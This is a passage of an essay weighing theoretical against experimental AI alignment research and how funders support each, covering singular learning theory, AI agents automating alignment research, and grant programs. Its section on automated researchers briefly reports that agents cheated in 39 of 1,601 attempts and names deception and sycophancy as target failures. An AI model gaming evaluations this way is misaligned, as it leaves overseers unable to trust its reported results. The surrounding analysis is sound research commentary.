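The two sides are partly talking about different stages of research. Altair is right that a good concept can come before any experiment, and that a researcher who doesn't yet know what to measure gains little from measuring. But he wants his theorems to help people build safe systems, and that requires finding out how far a given system behaves like an agent. This is an empirical question, and the commenter called it perhaps the most important one for the field to answer. One of Altair's own examples also supports experimental work.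 He notes that nuclear physicists got the first chain reactions mostly right on the first try, but Enrico Fermi's team had already built about thirty smaller test piles to measure how neutrons behaved.

### A theory that does meet real networks

Singular learning theory (SLT) is one example of such a connection. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behavior. Timaeus, a nonprofit research group, applies the theory to AI safety.

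Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how complex a trained network's solution is. A network's loss is its error on the training task. Some parameter settings near the trained ones have a loss within a small amount ε of the trained network's loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε raised to the power λ.

If a model has two parameters, a and b, and its loss is a² + b², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is a², b can take any value without changing the loss, so these settings form a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is ½. The second λ is lower because the loss constrains only one parameter. In a real network, researchers estimate λ by randomly nudging the trained parameters, keeping them near their starting values, and recording how much the loss rises on average.

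Watanabe's theory also predicts which solutions learning will favor. After n training examples, with average loss L, an ideal Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of roughly

nL + λ log n.

With little data, the learner may give more weight to a simple solution that makes more errors. As the amount of data n grows, the error term grows faster than the complexity term, and at some point the learner shifts to a more accurate and more complex solution. The theory therefore predicts that learning can happen in stages. Real networks aren't trained in a Bayesian way, so experiments are needed to check whether they follow this prediction.

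Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues at Timaeus and partner institutions published such an experiment in 2025. They trained a two-layer language model with about three million parameters for 50,000 steps and estimated λ throughout. They used flat stretches in the λ curve to divide training into five stages, then looked for changes in what the model could do. By about step 900 it had learned which words tend to follow which, and by about step 6,500, longer common phrases. Over the next 2,000 steps it developed parts that look back at the previous word. Between about steps 8,500 and 17,000 it combined these into a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. Most of the boundaries between stages were barely visible in the loss curve alone.

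This is a success for a quantity that came from pure mathematics, but the model was tiny and the researchers interpreted the stages after seeing the curve. A later result is closer to what alignment needs. In January 2026, Wang and Daniel Murfet trained small networks to judge whether parentheses balance. Two different algorithms fit the training data perfectly but gave different answers on some new cases. Wang and Murfet could influence which algorithm the network learned by changing the mix of training data according to the learning coefficients of the two solutions. Soares worries about this kind of situation, in which two systems look the same in training but differ outside it. Nobody has yet used this method to influence what a network learns when the thing learned is as complicated as a goal.

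SLT's success supports theory in general more than it supports agent foundations. SLT describes how a model fits data and does not cover goals, decisions or successors. Its practitioners also constantly test their claims on networks, which Altair considers unnecessary for his own work. A reader of Ngo's retrospective named SLT among the most solid work in AI safety. Ngo counted it mainly in favor of mainstream learning theory, and credited agent foundations with other items on the reader's list, such as theories of agency that use causal graphs. He added, fairly, that none of this work came from the program of hands-on experiments with language models.

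### The laboratories' case, and what automation changes

The AI companies argue for experiments on the grounds that the systems in question now exist. Anthropic's first paper, quoted in *What just happened?*, described most alignment research as specialized, limited to a sub-problem, or speculative. It argued that if researchers can address a problem directly, "one needs a good excuse for not doing so". The paper said that the lack of capable general-purpose AI had once been such an excuse, but that large language models had removed that excuse.

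*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment needs ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to what users intend, rather than a single clever insight. It also holds that current alignment isn't yet good enough to leave the rest to AI researchers.

Ngo objects that this program has had a large hidden downside. In its first paper, Anthropic set out to build a capable assistant so that it would have something to align. At OpenAI, alignment researchers helped develop training from human feedback. Raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to an earlier one with 175 billion. OpenAI then used the technique in ChatGPT, which brought enormous investment into AI. Someone else might have done the same soon afterwards, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the objection gives funders a reason to distinguish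 experiments that mainly reveal or reduce unsafe behavior from those that mainly make a product more useful.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) that the field had far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They had AI agents work on one open problem, how to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers.

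Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended this to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. The agents were scored on how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed, averaged over three to five tests so that the score was zero if any one test showed no improvement. The agents couldn't copy behavior from a stronger model, and the evaluators rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

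The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, since the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

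In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best method brought the model to 65% on a behavioral audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is a small example of a weaker system aligning a stronger one, but the two models scored 156 and 158 on the capability index Chen and colleagues used. The trial therefore provides little evidence about aligning a system far more capable than whoever is checking it.

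The study also depended on failures that somebody already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements last through much more training on other tasks, and they note that some failures may appear only when agents work independently for days. Their monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, but the agents weren't trying hard to hide it. Soares predicted in 2022 that scores on alignment tests would improve before the jump and create a false sense of security. Both he and someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would expect these results.

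The agents in the study cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour. So paying people to devise fixes is becoming poor value where a good test already exists. People are still needed to work out how to detect failures that have no test, which is a job for experimenters as well as theorists.

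## Who pays for theoretical alignment research now, and is it neglected?

In the summer of 2024, a little over a month after MIRI closed its agent foundations team and he lost his job, Abram Demski still had no funding, though he had applied for grants and looked for jobs. He mainly studied when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep the properties that make it safe, and people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue. He opened a page on Patreon, where supporters pay monthly, because he preferred direct support from people who valued his work to regularly justifying it in grant applications. The top tier was $50 a month until readers urged him to add a higher one, and someone quickly signed up at $500.

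A month is not long to wait for a grant, so Demski's case is weak evidence that the field lacks money. It does illustrate how funding changed after the closure. Donors had supported MIRI, which paid its researchers, but afterwards each theorist had to persuade a grantmaker who might know little about the subject.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports many individuals, is an obvious place for theorists to apply. *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, or about $37,000 each, and accepted 37% of applications. A grant of that size can support one researcher for some months, but not a team. About a tenth of the recommended money went to 52 grantees who asked the fund not to publish reports on them, so outsiders can't calculate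 exactly how much theorists received.

Small grants also limit how carefully anyone can judge the work. No fund could afford to review a $37,000 grant as thoroughly as Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI in 2016, so evaluators probably rely heavily on a theorist's reputation among the few people who follow the subject. They may miss good work by someone unknown, or keep funding an agenda that only people close to it admire.

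Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, most of the fund's grants go to reducing existential risk from AI, and Tallinn's priorities include efforts to restrict AI. A donor who shares the worries behind agent foundations may therefore prefer to spend money on policy, as MIRI now does.

### What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025

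In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research, on which it expected to spend about $40 million over five months. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) it listed 21 research areas and offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It starred eight favorite areas, six of which concern how language models misbehave and how to prevent it. It set a high bar for three others and encouraged applicants to choose different areas if they could. Two of the three were conceptual research on the risks from powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and most agent foundations proposals would fall under one of these. The high bar also applied to one experimental area, building more transparent language models.

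Open Philanthropy also invited theoretical work on neural networks. It pointed out that people trust nuclear power plants and rockets because of tested theories, and it wanted something similar for AI. One starred area was estimating the probability of very rare misbehavior from a network's internal structure. If a model did something disastrous once in a billion conversations, a million test conversations would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it. An unstarred area was the theory of inductive biases, meaning the tendency of training to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. This area includes singular learning theory.

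Open Philanthropy accepted much of the case for theory. It wrote that most current safety techniques depend on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely, and that going further seemed to require "fundamental research toward a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave. It disagreed with agent foundations researchers mainly about whether that theory should start from trained networks or from ideal agents. It also warned that the list was biased toward areas its evaluators knew. The high bar may therefore partly reflect the evaluators' expertise.

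Spending then grew quickly. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put its technical AI safety grants at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The organization had concluded that better AI made empirical safety work more tractable, and that the main shortages were now money and talent rather than useful research paradigms. Agent foundations researchers, by contrast, think the field still lacks the concepts it needs.

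The preference for work on real networks goes back further. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records $16.6 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for such projects in April 2022. Later grants include $412,500 over two years for a Canadian team working on safer AI agents, which the University of Waterloo announced in December 2025, and $1 million for the ELLIS Institute Tübingen safety group of Maksym Andriushchenko, who trained in machine learning.

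### Government money for mathematics

The British government is a newer source of money for mathematicians. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists. By February 2026, new partners had brought the total to £27 million. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000.

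AISI wrote in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it had deliberately picked areas it thought the safety community underrated, and it listed them roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. AI companies helped pay for the project. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced $7.5 million for it and said it wanted to support independent research and conceptual approaches that people could pursue outside the leading laboratories.

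Several of the funded projects are mathematical. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Ben Van Roy will build a general model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. This might let people predict which solution a network will reach.

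All of this is theoretical alignment research, but little of it is agent foundations. Van Roy's project comes closest because it studies where a system's bad goals might come from, although it starts from a training process rather than an ideal reasoner. Work on logical uncertainty or trust in successors would not fit easily alongside these projects.

The money may also be temporary. When AISI announced the grants, it said a second round would open that summer. It now says on the project's website that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

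The larger British program is Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research. In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the plan was for people and AI systems to write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and specify which outcomes would be harmful. An AI system would then have to come with a proof that its actions were safe enough. Since nobody knows the exact probabilities, the proof would have to cover a whole class of models 𝓜:

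P_M(harm) ≤ ε for every model M in 𝓜,

where ε is the risk that society has agreed to accept. For an AI system balancing a power grid, 𝓜 might contain every pattern of demand and equipment failure that engineers consider possible. Finding the proof could be very hard, but a small, trusted program could check it.

ARIA set aside up to £3.5 million for the first year of theoretical work in its Safeguarded AI program and an estimated £1.9 million for a second phase, together about 9% of the program's budget. Most of the 22 projects described in *Safeguarded AI: TA1.1 R&D Creators* develop languages for modeling systems and checking claims about them. The clearest case of agent foundations was Vanessa Kosoy's project, which is part of her learning-theoretic agenda. If ARIA had divided the first year's money equally among the projects, hers would have received about £160,000.

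ARIA now lists Kosoy's project and six others as closed, which may only mean that their planned terms ended. Fernando Rosas's project is still active. He studies what variables and level of detail a model of the world needs, which is close to Wentworth's question about natural concepts.

In November 2025 ARIA canceled an £18 million machine learning phase shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. ARIA put the money into the mathematical tools instead, so that general-purpose AI systems could use them. This is close to Nesov's recommendation that people prepare the formal groundwork and AI systems do much of the later work.

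The pivot also took the program further from alignment. Nora Ammann, the new director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis* (2026) that countries had become less likely to agree in time to require such proofs for powerful AI. The first applications are now in cybersecurity, where AI systems would write software with proofs that it is secure. Ammann reported in May 2026 that ARIA had committed all the money for tools, including theory, and that the program would end in late 2027. ARIA still accepts proposals, but only from teams building verified security software.

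### Rebuilding a field without MIRI

Theorists have meanwhile built new institutions. The first ILIAD conference, in the summer of 2024, aimed to bring more than 100 people to Berkeley for five days. It had separate tracks for agent foundations, singular learning theory, causal models of incentives, and computational mechanics, which studies how systems store and process information. The confirmed speakers included Kosoy, Wentworth, and Demski's former colleague Scott Garrabrant.

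The organizers planned a second conference of similar size for August 2025 and added peer-reviewed proceedings (*Announcing ILIAD2*, 2025). They planned for 150 to 200 people at the August 2026 conference (*Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID*, 2026). Tickets were free each time, and the organizers offered help with travel and accommodation to people who needed it.

Iliad, the nonprofit behind the conferences, now also trains people. *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* (2026) describes a three- or four-week introductory course in technical alignment, with $5,000 for travel and housing, and a three-month research fellowship that pays $6,000 a month. Iliad selects applicants by their estimated mathematical strength. It later added three more fellowship cohorts to start before the end of 2026, arguing that advanced AI might arrive soon and the field needed people quickly. *Iliad Education Roles*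 reports tenfold growth in applicants from one course to the next since April.

The fellowship grew out of a six-week residency that Iliad ran with PIBBSS, a research organization founded by Ammann and now called Principles of Intelligence. Participants received $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. According to a PIBBSS announcement, the goal was for them to win philanthropic funding and continue their research. The mentors had experience connecting deep mathematics with machine learning experiments.

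These programs therefore increase both the number of researchers and the demand for grants. If the largest funder keeps a high bar for conceptual work, graduates will have good reason to choose theory about neural networks, even if they started out interested in something else.

Rapid growth in applications is evidence of interest, but a donor would also want to know how many participants still do this research a year or two later. MATS, a much larger training program for AI safety research in general, says that more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. The Iliad fellowship began only in 2026, so it is too early for a comparable figure.

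MATS also supports the case for small grants to young institutions. Coefficient Giving gave MATS's predecessor $250,000 in 2019, when it was a students' side project. MATS's first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. But Coefficient Giving chose this example because it had turned out well, and many small programs never grow.

### Has theory gained what MIRI-style work lost?

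Theory in general has more money than it did when MIRI closed its team. The Alignment Project did not exist then, and ARIA's first theory grants were only beginning. It is harder to say whether theory's share of funding has grown, because the available figures cover different categories. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Coefficient Giving's own figure for technical AI safety that year was $46 million. The second category is apparently broader, so comparing the $12 million with the $157 million for 2025 would greatly exaggerate the growth.

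None of these totals separates theory from experiments. A generous estimate of British theory funding, counting all of the Alignment Project's money plus ARIA's original theory budget, is £32.4 million, or about $43 million at the exchange rate Transformer used. That money is spread over several years, and it is little more than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety in 2025 alone. The AI companies' spending on their own safety teams would add to Coefficient Giving's total. Funding for theory has grown, but experiments almost certainly still receive much more.

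The evidence suggests that MIRI-style work has lost support. Its main employer has gone, and the largest funder has set a high bar for the categories it fits best. Most of the new British money went to other kinds of mathematics, and the ARIA project closest to MIRI-style work has closed. The conferences and fellowships now do some of what MIRI did to bring people together, but a conference place or three months' support is a poor substitute for a salary. The size of the loss is uncertain because private donations and unpublished grants could offset part of it.

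### Would somebody else have paid?

A donor cares about neglect because it affects how much a grant changes. Suppose a theory project has a 4% chance of being useful and an empirical project has a 20% chance, but they cost the same and would be equally valuable if they succeeded. Suppose also that without this donor, 80% of the theory work would go unfunded, compared with 10% of the empirical work. Multiplying these percentages gives 3.2% for theory and 2% for empirical work, so the theory grant has the higher expected value even though the empirical project is five times as likely to be useful.

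The ranking is fragile. It reverses if more than 16% of the empirical work would otherwise go unfunded, or if the theory project's chance of being useful is below 2.5%.

The simple calculation also leaves something out. If another funder would have paid for the empirical project, this donor's grant frees that funder's money for something else. Write p for the project's chance of being useful, u for the fraction that would otherwise go unfunded, and r for the chance that whatever the freed money buys is useful. The grant is then worth

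u × p + (1 − u) × r.

With the same invented numbers, the empirical grant overtakes the theory grant once r is above about 1.7%:

| Invented case | Theory grant | Empirical grant |
|---|---|---|
| Freed money ignored | 0.8 × 4% = 3.2% | 0.1 × 20% = 2.0% |
| 25% of the empirical work would go unfunded | 3.2% | 0.25 × 20% = 5.0% |
| Freed money buys work with a 2% chance | 3.2% + 0.2 × 2% = 3.6% | 2.0% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8% |

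When other donors pay for experiments that a large funder would have supported, the money this frees is probably quite valuable. Coefficient Giving wrote in its 2026 letter that funding still fell well short of the opportunities across its focus areas. So the fact that experiments have a large funder is a weaker reason to support theory than it first appears.

More neglected projects also tend to have a lower chance of success. When several informed funders turn down a project, it is more likely to go unfunded, but their refusals are also a reason to think it less promising. Refusals are weaker evidence against agent foundations projects than against projects in most fields, because few evaluators know the subject. Still, a donor who counts refusals as evidence of neglect should also consider them when estimating the chance of success.

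The 4% in the example may be too high for a typical grant. Dewey's 10% was his estimate for a mature version of the whole HRAD agenda, and a single grant funds only a small part of the work needed to reach that stage. A donor who thinks a success in theoretical research would be worth several times as much as one in experimental research can multiply the theory side of the comparison by that factor.
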